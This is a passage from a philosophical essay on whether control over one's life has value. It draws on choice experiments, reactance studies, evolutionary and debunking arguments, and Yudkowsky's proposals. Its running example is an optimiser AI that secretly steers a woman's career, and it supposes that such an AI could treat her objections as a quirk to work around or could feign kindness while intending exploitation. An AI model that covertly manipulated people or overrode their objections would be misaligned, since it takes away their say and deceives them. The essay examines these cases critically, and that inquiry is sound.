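People will give up control for enough extra pay. In *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2020), 108 students played a card game under two simulated managers. One let them pick their own cards, while the other told them which deck to choose and made them repeat the round if they disobeyed. The students were then asked to imagine playing again and say which manager they would work for if the controlling one paid more, by various amounts. When he paid $1 more, 64 per cent still preferred to choose for themselves, but this fell to 36 per cent at $2 more and 7 per cent at $8 more.

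Students were also less willing to give up money for choice when both offers were below $5. They had learned that $5 was typical pay, and DeCaro and colleagues treat it as the line between a gain and a loss. For pay gaps of up to $4, an average of 30 per cent preferred to choose when both offers were below that line, compared with 38 per cent when both were above it. DeCaro and colleagues think that people focus more on money, and less on freedom, when they face a loss. But giving up $1 takes a third of a $3 offer and only a ninth of a $9 offer, so the larger proportional cost of choosing may explain some of the difference. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues used real losses and found that people were just as reluctant to delegate as they were with gains.

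The job offers were imaginary, and the controlling manager was rude. Some students may have been willing to give up a dollar just to avoid the rudeness of being told "Always do as I say", and a tactful optimiser would not speak to Ruth that way.

In an earlier invented example, Ruth had 70 units of happiness in the chosen life and 90, or 29 per cent more, in the arranged one. If she valued control over her life in the same proportion as the average principal in Zurich, she would need only 17 per cent more happiness to give it up, so she would take the arranged life. If she were like the average participant choosing between shapes, she would need about 44 per cent more than she expected from her own choices, so she would turn it down. Both figures are weak evidence of how a real person would choose between two such lives. Most of these participants were students playing for small sums, and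 the sums in Zurich were still small when the stakes were doubled. None of the participants had to live with an adviser's choice for forty years.

### Handing decisions to machines

The advisers in the shapes experiment were computer algorithms, and the participants knew it. People are reluctant to rely on better algorithms in forecasting too. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could have some small effect on the result.

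An optimiser could use this. It might show Ruth its plan for her career and let her change a few details, and she might then be happy to accept the rest. If a small say is all she wants, that would be an easy way to satisfy her, but it would also make it easy to get her to give up control over everything else.

These experiments date from 2016 and 2017, before many people had used a capable AI assistant, so we can't assume that people would respond the same way now. Someone who has let an assistant manage her diary for a year may be more willing to delegate, or less willing because she has learned what it gets wrong.

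### From a preference to a value

Economists call the value of a decision "intrinsic" when the payoffs don't account for it. That doesn't show that the decision has final value, because someone who pays to decide may be paying for the pleasure of deciding. The experiments are better at ruling out distrust and the hope of choosing better than at ruling out enjoyment. People who think autonomy matters only as a means to welfare can therefore accept all the results, though Freundt and colleagues' results are harder for them to explain, since choosing between two gambles you like equally can't be much fun.

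On a desire theory of welfare, satisfying this preference directly makes people better off, as it would Ruth if she had always wanted to find her own way. A desire theorist who counts only informed desires can add that the participants generally knew the odds and still wanted to choose. Owens and colleagues similarly note that people who lose money by misjudging their own abilities are worse off, but it isn't clear that people who knowingly spend money on control are.

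The desire theorist must also apply the same reasoning to the people who paid not to choose. Having someone else decide satisfies a desire of theirs, so an optimiser that insisted on their autonomy would make them worse off in that respect. An optimiser should therefore find out what each person wants rather than rely on one figure for how much autonomy is worth to people.

On other theories of welfare, the preference for control is only evidence that control is good for people. A hedonist needs to know whether deciding makes people happier, and people often pay for things that don't. But DeCaro and colleagues found that students were more satisfied with the same winnings when they had picked the cards themselves (8.9 compared with 8.1 on an 11-point scale), though picking made much less difference when the results were poor. An objective list theorist such as Wall can say that autonomy is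 good for Tom even if he would pay to have less of it. Such a theorist may still count the fact that so many people want control as some support for the list, if people tend to want what is good for them, but how much support it gives depends on why they want control.

All the participants also knew who was deciding, whereas Ruth doesn't. Some of them may have been paying only to *feel* in control, and an optimiser that worked in secret could give them that feeling for free. But hardly anyone in Zurich would pay to roll the dice, although rolling your own dice feels more like being in charge than watching someone else do it. People did pay to choose between projects, pictures and gambles, where their decisions made a difference. This is weak evidence that they wanted agency and not just a sense of taking part. A direct test would be to ask people what they would give up to make sure that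 nobody was secretly overruling them.

If autonomy is a right to decide, the size of the premium matters less. Ruth might be willing to sell her coat for £5, but that doesn't entitle a passer-by to take it and leave £5 on the chair. The principals in Zurich set the terms on which they would give up a decision, and the agent took over only if he met them. If an optimiser worked out how much extra happiness Ruth would accept in exchange for a decision, then made the decision and gave her that happiness without asking, she wouldn't have agreed to the exchange.

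## Evolutionary explanations of resistance to losing control

Natural selection may have given people the wish to control their own lives, because animals that let others control them would often have left fewer descendants. If so, people would have this wish whether or not autonomy is valuable for its own sake. The wish may also be misplaced when an optimiser is aiming for exactly what Ruth wants for herself.

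### Wanting what is no longer available

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when something threatens or removes a freedom people believe they have, they become motivated to restore it. He called this motivation *reactance*. One sign of reactance is that people like an option more after losing it.

Eyres (1974), in *The Effect of Implied Threats to Behavioural Freedoms*, describes the early experiments, including one in which Thomas Hammock and Brehm had people rank nine candy bars and promised them a choice later. In the next room, an assistant instead handed each person the bar they had ranked third, with their fourth choice also on display. The experimenter then claimed to have recorded the rankings incorrectly and asked for them again. People now ranked the third bar lower and the fourth higher. A control group that never expected a choice didn't show this pattern, so the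 broken promise seems to have mattered.

People can even come to like their favourite option less when they are told to choose it. In an experiment from 1963, children ranked some toys and learned that they could keep whichever they wanted. A week later, the experimenter told each of them that another child had said they *had* to choose their favourite, and they then ranked that toy lower. An optimiser that ordered Ruth to take the job she most wanted might make her want it less.

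People can resist losing an option even when nobody is giving orders. Brehm and two colleagues offered people a choice of films, then told each person that their second favourite had failed to arrive. People often ranked the missing film higher than before, and did so more often when choosing from three films than from six.

Mazis (1975), in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, looked for reactance outside the laboratory. In January 1972 the county that includes Miami banned detergents containing phosphates. About two months later, interviewers questioned 76 women there and 45 in Tampa, where the detergents were still legal. The Miami women gave phosphate detergents an average rating of 8.6 across seven qualities on an 11-point scale, compared with 8.0 from the Tampa women. But the Miami women might simply have learned to appreciate phosphates by washing clothes without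 them.

Mazis therefore also compared women within Miami. Some could go on buying their usual brand in a new formula, while others had to change brands:

| Miami women | Phosphate detergents | Phosphate-free detergents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept their brand (23) | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| Had to change brand (44) | 8.6 | 7.0 |

Compared with the other women, those who had lost their brand thought worse of the detergents they now had to use, but no better of the banned ones. Mazis found no significant differences between the phosphate-free brands, which is some reason to attribute the lower opinions to reactance rather than to poor detergent, though people may also distrust an unfamiliar brand.

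Reactance is not always easy to produce. In a 1968 experiment, John Sensenig and Brehm told students that a partner had decided which side they would both argue in an essay, and that side was always the one the student already favoured. Students who expected the partner to make five such decisions moved away from their own opinion more than students whose partner had politely asked. Those who expected only one decision did not. Eyres ran two experiments on this pattern, and neither confirmed it. In the second, students facing a single imposed decision tended to go along with it. Students who received no message also drifted from their earlier opinions, so some apparent reactance may be people answering differently the second time.

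Later studies find a modest average effect. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies and found a correlation of 0.20 between how strongly a message threatened people's freedom and how much reactance they showed.

It isn't clear whether reactance is innate. Worchel's encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory* describes two-year-olds who were more likely to go for a toy behind a high barrier when the toy within easy reach was of a different type. But the textbook page *Psychological Reactance* reports that in a 1974 study by Allen and Allen, preschoolers liked a toy less after it was forbidden, while fourth graders liked it more. Evolved traits can appear late, as beards do, but older children have also had more time to learn that adults tend to forbid desirable toys.

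Researchers have written little about how reactance evolved. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in the review *Don't Tread on Me*, say only that freedom of choice may have evolutionary roots, since weighing options is probably adaptive. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, call existing theories of the motives behind reactance incomplete and largely speculative. Anyone explaining reactance by natural selection has to rely on evidence from animals and small human societies.

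### Control as a way of finding things out

One explanation is that control keeps an animal informed and flexible. Suppose each of two bushes independently has berries on half of all days. A bird that can check both and then choose will eat on 75 per cent of days, compared with 50 per cent for a bird confined to one bush. Selection could therefore favour birds that like having options and trying them, even on days when this gains them nothing.

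Many animals will press a lever or dig for food even when identical food is lying in a dish nearby, which psychologists call contrafreeloading. *Free food or earned food?* (Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus, 1997), a review of the research, argues that the animals are gathering information. A source of food that is worse today may unexpectedly become the best one, so it is useful to keep checking it. This explanation predicts that animals will stop when they can't spare the time, and they do contrafreeload less when they are hungrier or the work is harder. Long training might explain some of the results, since an animal may come to like a lever it associates with food, but animals also contrafreeload without any training.

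Bean, Mason and Bateson (1999), in *Contrafreeloading in Starlings*, tested the idea more directly. They gave eight starlings an open dish of turkey crumbs and a second dish of crumbs mixed with sand, covered by a plastic film that the birds had to pierce. The birds ate mostly from the open dish when the film was transparent and mostly from the sand when it was opaque. If they had merely enjoyed digging, they would have dug equally through both kinds of film.

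In a second experiment, twelve other starlings spent three days with four dishes of different quality. Bean and colleagues then took away the best dish and filled the others with only sand. Nine of the twelve birds went first to the dish that had been second best, so they had learned something useful. But birds that had worked less for their food did about as well on this test, and making birds hungry reduced their digging without noticeably reducing their knowledge. So starlings may not work for food in order to learn, even though they learn while doing it. Bean and colleagues suggest that their sample may have been too small, or the test too crude, to detect a difference.

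*Contrafreeloading and Its Influencing Factors in Budgerigars* (2024), a preprint, reports that researchers had considered domestic cats the only species that doesn't contrafreeload. The proposed explanation is that cats hunt by sitting and waiting, so they have less use for energetic searching. That is plausible, but researchers thought of it after seeing the result, and it would be more convincing if other ambush hunters didn't contrafreeload either. The preprint counts budgerigars among the species that prefer to work because 10 of their 18 first choices were for the food that was harder to get, but chance alone would often produce that many.

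Experiments on choice itself test the desire for control more directly than experiments in which starlings dig for crumbs, because a starling that eats from the open dish has also chosen where to eat. In 1975 Charles Catania reported that pigeons preferred a stage with two working keys to a stage with one. Each key in the pair delivered food on the same schedule as the single key, so the second key gained them no extra food. If selection favoured a preference for options because they are usually useful, we would expect animals to show it even when an extra option brings no benefit.

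Bonnie Perdue and colleagues found something similar in capuchin and rhesus monkeys in 2014. The monkeys had to complete several computer tasks, and could either pick the order or have the computer assign one. Once they were used to the set-up, all of them preferred to pick. In a further test, the computer assigned an order that the monkey had picked before. Some still preferred to pick, but less strongly. This is the nearest thing in animal research to Ruth's arranged life, and it suggests that some monkeys mind slightly even when they get what they would have chosen. They may also have wanted a different order that day.

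Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the founders of self-determination theory, argue that the need for autonomy evolved because a creature that regulates its own behaviour can coordinate its needs and adjust when circumstances change, whereas one that others easily control may follow them into harm. Psychologists have linked autonomy to well-being in many countries, but they haven't tested this evolutionary claim in the same way. People in every country might share the need because it evolved, or because they all learn that being controlled has unpleasant results.

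If people want control only for the information it brings, an optimiser could give them that information without giving up any control. It could show Ruth in detail what her life as a nurse would be like, and she would then have as little reason to try nursing as the starlings had to dig under transparent film. But people in Munuera and colleagues' experiment still wanted to choose when they knew the odds, so the wish for control can persist even when it is no longer useful.

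### Helpers with interests of their own

Another explanation is that those who steer you usually do it partly for themselves. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers showed why this should hold even for parents. A daughter shares about half her genes with a full brother, in the sense relevant to selection, while their mother is equally related to both. Selection therefore favours mothers who want a daughter to help her brother whenever he gains more than she loses, but it favours daughters who help only when he gains more than twice what they lose.

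Suppose that staying at home to look after her full brother would lower Ruth's reproductive success by 3 units and raise his by 5. Their mother is equally related to both children, so selection on her genes would favour Ruth staying. Selection on Ruth's genes would not, because her brother's gain counts half as much as her own, and half of 5 is less than 3. Trivers concluded that children can't rely on their parents for disinterested guidance. Selection should lead children to resist some of that guidance, though not all, because parents also know things that children don't.

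Richard Dawkins and John Krebs extended the point to animal signals in 1978, arguing that an animal often signals to get another animal to act for the signaller's benefit. An anglerfish, for example, dangles a lure that looks like a worm, and smaller fish swim up to it. Selection then favours victims that are harder to fool, which in turn favours better lures. In a later paper they predicted that animals with shared interests would use quiet signals that take little energy, because a receiver with no need to be wary will respond to a faint signal.

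There is good evidence for parts of this. In some ant species, the workers shift the colony's ratio of sisters to brothers away from the ratio that would best suit the queen, their mother. Extending this from ants to Ruth is conjecture. People do resist more when they notice that someone intends to persuade them, and Rosenberg and colleagues report that even a favour can arouse reactance if it comes with pressure to return it. We would expect this if resistance evolved to guard against people who want something from us. But *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* treats concern about deception and threats to freedom as separate motives. If they are separate, selection might have produced a wariness of cheats without producing the wish for control.

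### Ganging up on would-be rulers

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks the important danger was domination. In groups of chimpanzees or gorillas, strong males push the others around. Boehm surveyed accounts of several dozen small human societies and found that followers often kept their leaders in check instead. They mocked or ignored a man who gave orders, or moved away from him, and if he persisted they might throw him out or kill him. The !Kung of the Kalahari routinely belittled a successful hunter's kill so that he wouldn't start to think of himself as a chief. Boehm called this arrangement a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, because the followers together dominate anyone who would like to dominate them.

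He argued that our ancestors lived like this long enough to affect human evolution. People who were quick to notice bossiness and join others against it would have lost less food and fewer mates to bullies.

The observations of mockery, desertion and execution come from ethnographers who lived with such groups or collected accounts of them. The evolutionary history is much harder to check, because resentment leaves no physical remains. David Erdal and Andrew Whiten objected in 1994 that a group will end up roughly equal without a reversed hierarchy if each person refuses to let anyone else get ahead at their expense. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that ancient societies were probably more varied than the small mobile bands on which the standard picture is based, and that some were settled and unequal. Boehm also allowed that people like to dominate when they can and will submit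 when resisting would do them too much harm. That seems true, but it makes his theory hard to refute, because both rebellion and submission are consistent with it.

All three explanations could be partly right. They differ about when people should object, as this table shows for three situations:

| Situation | If control keeps options open | If it guards against manipulators | If it guards against rulers | What researchers found |
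| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An option disappears by accident | Object | Accept | Accept | People often ranked the missing film higher |
| The one who decides has similar interests | Object | Accept | Object, if this gives them power | Control was worth more in Zurich when interests were closer |
| Somebody else loses an option | Accept | Accept | Object, if they are on your side | People show reactance on behalf of others |

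The first two findings count against the idea that people are only guarding against manipulators. A defender could say that the response is crude and, like a smoke alarm, reacts to harmless things because a false alarm does less harm than a missed fire. But if any obstacle may trigger the response, the idea predicts very little. The last finding fits Boehm's account best. Worchel adds that people can regain a sense of freedom by watching a member of their own group regain it. Still, nobody designed these experiments to compare evolutionary theories, and people might learn to behave in all these ways rather than inherit the tendency, for example if their siblings often took their toys when they were children.

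Schumpe and Leander report that people show more reactance just before a restriction begins than after it has taken effect. This makes sense if the purpose of reactance is to get freedom back, since there is no point in fighting for what is permanently lost. The finding also means that the strength of the feeling is a poor guide to the size of the loss. Ruth loses at least as much when an optimiser takes over her career permanently as when it only threatens to, but she may mind less once the matter is settled.

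### The case for discounting the feeling

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by showing that what caused it had no connection with its truth. If you learned that somebody had slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won at Waterloo, you should stop trusting your belief that he did, unless you had other evidence. Guy Kahane set out the general form of such arguments in 2011. Applied to autonomy, it goes like this:

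1. People believe that losing control of their lives is bad in itself because they evolved an aversion to losing it.
2. The aversion evolved because it helped their ancestors to leave descendants, and it would have done so whether or not losing control is bad in itself.
3. So the belief is unjustified unless there is some independent reason to hold it.

A related argument is that the aversion to losing control misfires when Ruth objects to her optimiser. The aversion evolved as a protection against parents, rivals and bullies, who had ends of their own, whereas the optimiser shares Ruth's ends. *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* notes that, on Brehm's theory, people try to regain their freedom even when this isn't best for them. An optimiser might conclude that Ruth's objection is a quirk it should work around.

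Defenders of autonomy could answer that they have arguments as well as an aversion to losing control. Darwall has a theory of the authority people have to make claims on each other, and Quinn has one about what it means for a person's life to be hers. But both theories draw support from our reactions to cases. Darwall describes a middle-aged woman whose parents keep telling her to eat her broccoli, a situation much like those in Brehm's experiments. If we side with her because we would feel reactance in her place, the debunker can fairly challenge our judgment.

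The first premise has the weakest evidence. None of the three explanations is well enough established to account for why people mind losing control, and if people learned to mind it from experience, the argument has to be about learning rather than evolution. That may not help defenders of autonomy much, because someone who learned to resist losing control only because it usually turned out badly would have learned only that having control is useful, which doesn't show that it has final value.

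### Concern for welfare evolved too

The usual reply is that the argument would also discredit values we have no intention of giving up. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street pointed out that natural selection has influenced nearly everything people value. We think that pain is bad and that our children's lives matter, and creatures who thought otherwise would have left fewer descendants. Street was arguing against *realism* about value, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitudes are. She argued that if realism were true, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for selection to have pushed us towards the right values.

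Kahane showed how this causes trouble for people who want to debunk only some values. If an evolved aversion can't justify the belief that losing control is bad, it is hard to see how one could justify the belief that pain is bad. The optimiser would then have no more reason to care about Ruth's happiness than about her autonomy, and so no reason to arrange her life.

A welfarist who uses evolution to debunk the value of autonomy must explain why the same argument doesn't debunk the value of welfare. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offered an explanation in 2012. Selection can explain why people care about themselves and their relatives, but it would hardly favour caring just as much about strangers. They concluded that we must have reached the principle of equal concern by reasoning, so the debunking argument doesn't undermine it. Kahane replied that this principle is only about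 how widely to spread our concern, and that we still need the belief that welfare is worth caring about, which evolution explains rather well.

Someone who cares about autonomy could make the same argument. Selection may explain why Ruth hates being steered, but it less easily explains why she would refuse to steer a stranger who would never find out, even if she could gain by it. If equal concern for strangers' welfare survives the evolutionary challenge because selection wouldn't have favoured it, respect for strangers' choices may survive too. Boehm's theory weakens both cases a little, because a person known to respect others might have been less likely to be thrown out of the group.

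A hedonist can reply more convincingly that we know pain is bad by feeling it, whatever caused us to have such feelings, and that we have no comparable way of knowing it is bad to lose control without noticing. Ruth felt no worse for the optimiser's help. But this argument distinguishes pain from nearly everything else, not just from autonomy. Ruth also wouldn't notice if her friends at the rowing club secretly despised her. Anyone who thinks that would make her life worse can't use the hedonist's test to dismiss autonomy.

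### Where a value comes from

Kahane also pointed out that debunking arguments of this kind assume a realist view of value. If what is good for Ruth depends on what she values, there is no further fact that evolution might have led her to miss. Street herself thinks value depends on our attitudes. Similarly, a desire theorist of welfare can say that if Ruth wants to run her own life, it is good for her to run it, even if that desire evolved.

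The biological function of a feeling doesn't settle what the person who has it should care about. Parental love presumably evolved because parents who looked after their children passed on more of their genes. By that standard, a couple who adopt a child and love her are misdirecting their efforts, but few people would conclude that they have a reason to love her less, or that her happiness can matter to them only as a means to something else.

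Ruth's aversion to the optimiser may not even be a misfire in the biological sense. The optimiser pursues *her* ends, which are a job by the harbour, good company and perhaps a drier house. If it gives her a long, contented life without children, it has done nothing to pass on her genes, and an aversion that evolved to protect her reproduction would have correctly led her to resist. The debunker can call the aversion a misfire only by judging it against Ruth's own ends, and those may include finding her own way.

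Ruth may or may not still care about running her life after learning where the wish came from. Some people might give it up with relief, like Enoch's patient who would be glad to lose his fear of needles. Others would keep it, as adoptive parents keep their love and the Christian Scientist presumably would keep her faith. To respect non-alienation, an optimiser would have to find out which kind of person Ruth is without tampering with her answer.

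This helps Hurka and Wall less. They think autonomy is valuable for Tom even though he doesn't want it, so they can't appeal to his attitudes. If they accept that this belief comes from an evolved aversion, they need an independent reason to trust it. They could try to show that autonomy explains why other things, such as achievement, are good, but the debunker will ask where those judgements came from too.

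### When the guard should stay on duty

The misfire argument also depends on the optimiser sharing Ruth's ends. If she can't be sure that it does, her aversion may still be protecting her from exploitation. Watching how the optimiser behaves may not settle the question, because an exploiter has good reason to behave well at first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 optimisers that offer help intend to exploit people. All 80 of the well-meaning ones are kind in the first year, and so are 18 of the exploiters. Ruth's optimiser has been kind for a year. The chance that it is an exploiter has fallen only from 20 per cent to about 18 per cent (18 in 98). If all exploiters were capable enough to stay kind for the whole year, Ruth would learn nothing about her optimiser's intentions from its kindness that year.

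This reply supports the wish for control only as a means, so it gives Ruth no reason to object once she knows that the optimiser is on her side. Yudkowsky defends wanting to steer one's own future even then. For anyone who doesn't know that, the reply depends on how well resistance to control protects people from exploitation, and the research on reactance isn't encouraging. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who felt safe and certain reacted more strongly against a controlling message than against a supportive one, while people who felt uncertain reacted to both alike. An uncertain person may benefit from being told what to do, but she is also easier to exploit.

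Reactance also depends on noticing that someone is trying to control you, and people show less of it when the language is gentler. Ruth never noticed her optimiser, and she felt no reactance. If reactance evolved as a defence against manipulation, it evolved against manipulators about as clever as their victims. Faced with an optimiser far more capable than she is, Ruth is at least as likely to miss harmful control as to resist help, which is the error the debunker has in mind.

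## How an optimiser could help and still leave people in charge

If Ruth can't notice an optimiser steering her, her resistance won't protect her, so her protection depends on how its designers built it. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky asks what kind of help from a far more capable agent would leave people running their own lives. He sees two dangers. One is that help will cut the links between people's choices and the results. The other is that people will rely on it so heavily that they stop trying, as some children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds do because they have little reason to do anything.

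An optimiser could avoid the second danger by falsely telling people that it won't help, then helping in an emergency. Yudkowsky rejects this because people can want to steer their lives, not merely to believe that they do. He finds the first danger more philosophically interesting and illustrates it with money.

### Two gifts

An AI aims to ensure that you end up with at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone, so it gives you $250, and you earn the rest. On one view, you made 99.975 per cent of the money. On another, your work made no difference to the total, because if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the full $1,000,000.

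Yudkowsky compares this AI with one that gives you $1,000,000 outright, whatever it expects you to earn. Your final wealth depends on how hard you work:

| You earn | No AI | AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | AI gives $1,000,000 outright |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
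| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

If you earn $999,750, the outright gift is 4,000 times as large as the top-up. But the AI reduces the top-up by a dollar for every dollar you earn until you reach a million, whereas with the outright gift, every dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer. The larger gift therefore constrains your final wealth less. Some welfare benefits also fall by a dollar for each dollar the claimant earns.

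Neither the top-up nor the outright gift protects well against Yudkowsky's second danger if you know about the policy. The top-up removes any financial reason to earn money unless you can earn more than a million, and the outright gift makes earning more less urgent.

Someone who holds the first view can reply that once the AI has handed you $250 and left, you would end up with only $250 if you did nothing, so your wealth does depend on your work. People who hold the second view answer by comparing the case to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. It has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. Some people take only the closed box, reasoning that if they were going to take both, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the closed box empty. In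 the same way, if you were going to be idle, the AI would have foreseen it and given you a million.

Your work matters if we hold the $250 fixed, as one view does, but not if we hold the AI's policy fixed, as the other does. With a perfect forecaster, nobody ever receives $250 and then does nothing, so holding the policy fixed better reflects what could really happen. If the forecaster sometimes makes mistakes, someone who did nothing, contrary to its forecast, would end up with $250.

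### Whether the helper's reasoning matters

Suppose another AI's goal is for you to have exactly $1,999,750. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $1,000,000. It has done the same thing as the AI that makes an outright gift, with the same result, but the second view implies that it has left you with less control. An objector might worry that if what is good for you depends on a helper's calculations as well as its actions, it is hard to see how anything could help you safely.

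Yudkowsky replies that people sometimes care about how an outcome is reached as well as the outcome itself. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't mind who cured it, just as Marta wouldn't mind who cleaned up her estuary. But he does care whether he makes his own way in life, and he doesn't think he has to give up that preference because it is awkward for an AI.

A reader's comment under the essay offers a better answer, which is that what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard matters, and the algorithm it used doesn't. The two AIs behave the same way in the case that actually arises, but they would differ if you did nothing. The AI that makes an outright gift would leave you with $1,000,000, while the one with the exact target would give you $1,999,750. If two AIs would respond identically to everything you might do, you have the same control under both, even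 if they reason differently.

We already judge people in this way. Suppose two fathers each lose a game of chess to their daughters. The first played his best, and the second would have lost however badly his daughter played. Only the first girl has beaten her father, even if the moves were the same in both games.

Another comment suggests comparing the difference in results with the difference in your actions. If you earn an extra dollar while still below the million, you end up a dollar richer under the outright gift but no richer under the top-up. If an AI made up half of any shortfall, you would end up 50 cents richer, so control can come in degrees.

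However, it can be hard to know what an optimiser would have done if you had chosen differently. If it had predicted a different choice, it would have had different evidence about you, so we can't change only your decision and keep everything before it the same. This isn't much of a problem if the optimiser has announced its policy. Ruth's hasn't, so she can't find out what it would have done if she had stayed at nursing college. If people are to know how much control they have, an optimiser should therefore publish its policy and keep to it.

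Having a helper ready to step in doesn't always take away much of a person's control. A lifeguard makes a swimmer's mistakes less likely to kill her, but still leaves her to decide where to swim. Similarly, an AI that topped up everyone's income to $20,000 would make no difference to someone who earned $500,000. The second advertisement took more control from Ruth because its purpose was to settle which career she had.

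### Prediction without interference

A perfect forecaster could write down your earnings in advance and then do nothing. Your wealth would match the "No AI" column, and every dollar would still depend on your work. Yudkowsky similarly thinks determinism is harmless because physics settles the future *through* people's decisions. He thinks you lose control when another agent looks over the alternatives before you do and chooses the outcome. Prediction lets the AI do this, but you lose control only if the AI also acts on its prediction in a way that cancels out what you do.

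This helps with the optimiser that runs the local advertising and knows what career each placement would lead Ruth to. We can ask whether it would have put the advertisement somewhere else if she would have ignored it there. If not, it knew what career she would have but did not choose it for her.

One reader objects that even under the top-up, your future depends heavily on you. If you work hard, you earn a fortune and the AI adds very little. If you do nothing, the AI gives you the fortune. These lives are very different, even though you end up equally rich. The objection is fair. Control is always control over something in particular, and here the AI has settled your total wealth but not how you spend your days. Ruth might be happy for an optimiser to fix her income as long as it let her choose her own career.

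### Rules that don't adapt to anyone

Yudkowsky's own suggestion starts with the legal principle that courts should follow precedent, which makes the law predictable, so that people can sign contracts and make plans. He suggests that a powerful optimiser could give people a better world in a similar way, by improving the rules it runs on and then leaving those rules alone. People would spend their time praying to a god who answered prayers, but because gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, they learn how it works and build aeroplanes.

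A rule in this sense is more like a law of nature than a regulation. In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky gave ageing as an example of an existing rule he would like to replace. He also wanted the rules to be few enough for people to learn, and he thinks modern law fails badly at this.

If an optimiser chooses few enough rules, it can't choose everyone's life, even if it can foresee what everyone would do under them. Suppose it can set twenty features of the world, each in one of two ways. That gives it about a million possible worlds to choose from. If a billion people each have eight possible careers, the number of ways to assign careers to them has about 900 million digits. The optimiser could probably find a world in which Ruth becomes a surveyor, but it would then have very little choice left for steering anyone else. To leave Ruth in charge of her own life too, it has to choose the rules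 for everyone's benefit and not with her in mind.

Stability and simplicity aren't enough, though. The rule "Intervene whenever the person will later be grateful" is short and never changes, but it might allow everything that Ruth's optimiser did. To exclude that rule, we have to add that the rules can't treat a person differently because of a forecast about what she will do.

This leaves a lot of harm unprevented. The optimiser might abolish disease, but Ruth could still marry badly or waste years at a college she hates. It would foresee that Tom was about to lose his savings to a fraudster, but it couldn't warn him. A rule could allow anyone to request a forecast before signing a contract, but Tom, who hates making decisions, might sign without asking. A welfarist will find it hard to accept that something so capable should stand by. Yudkowsky claims only that any alternative ought to be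 at least as good as his proposal, not that his proposal is the best possible.

Some useful rules may also be impossible to apply without judgement. One reader suggested that the optimiser prevent accidental deaths and otherwise let people have fun, but this would require telling a climber who slips from one who has decided to let go. Another reader pointed out that the rules we want often depend on complicated human categories like "accidental". Someone replied that this may not matter as long as people can predict the results, as they can often predict a judge's decisions without being able to describe all of her thinking. But people can predict judges because judges think roughly as they do, and an optimiser would have to imitate that way of thinking on purpose.

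### Acting on what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper could tell Fred about his mistake, let him look inside, give him box B, or let him learn to choose more carefully. It could also secretly move the diamond into box A.

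Fred's *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Moving the diamond into the box Fred asked for gives him both that box and the diamond he wanted, and leaves him thinking he guessed correctly. Ruth's optimiser did much the same for her.

Under the full proposal, the AI would work out what humankind would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky builds in some caution:

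- The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer humankind towards a particular future.
- The harder it would be to explain a wish to people as they are now, the less that wish counts as a reason to bring something about.
- Where people's wishes can't be predicted because they depend on decisions not yet made, the AI should leave options open and wait.

He doesn't recommend that people treat each other this way. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should let Fred decide, because people are bad at working out what others would want and too fond of meddling. But he doesn't think a powerful machine should simply obey. He says that giving Fred a genie that warned him about a fatal wish and then granted it anyway would be like murder.

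Coherent extrapolated volition is compatible with stable rules. Yudkowsky intended it as a way of choosing what system to have, and thought it should probably choose a small set of understandable background rules instead of optimising the details of people's lives. Those rules would leave Ruth to choose her own career, although neither she nor anyone else would have voted for them.

Yudkowsky thinks his proposal keeps humankind in charge, because the AI takes its direction from human wishes and would shut down if those wishes were against it. But the AI would be following wishes people would have, not decisions they have made, so they might still have no say, as with hypothetical consent. He considers having a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no, so that at least one person would make an actual decision. He worries that people would reject good changes. Many Americans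 in 1800, for example, would have been horrified by things in the America of 2000 that nearly everyone now regards as progress.

### Measuring how much people can affect

Another approach is to have an AI increase people's power to act without guessing what they want. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*. It is the maximum amount of information that a person's actions can carry about the later state of the world:

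empowerment = max *I*(actions; later state)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much you learn about one thing by observing another. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose her actions.

Suppose Ruth can walk through any of eight doors, each leading to a different town. If you know which town she reached, you can work out which door she took. Identifying one of eight equally likely doors takes three yes-or-no answers (2³ = 8), so her empowerment is 3 bits. If two doors lead to each of only four towns, it is 2 bits. If every door leads to the same town, it is 0. It is also 0 if a lottery decides which of the eight towns she reaches, because her choice of door then has no effect on where she ends up.

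This measure supports the second view of the $250. Suppose you can choose any of the four levels of earnings in the table. With the outright gift, your choices lead to four different totals, which gives you 2 bits, but with the top-up they lead to only two, which gives you 1 bit.

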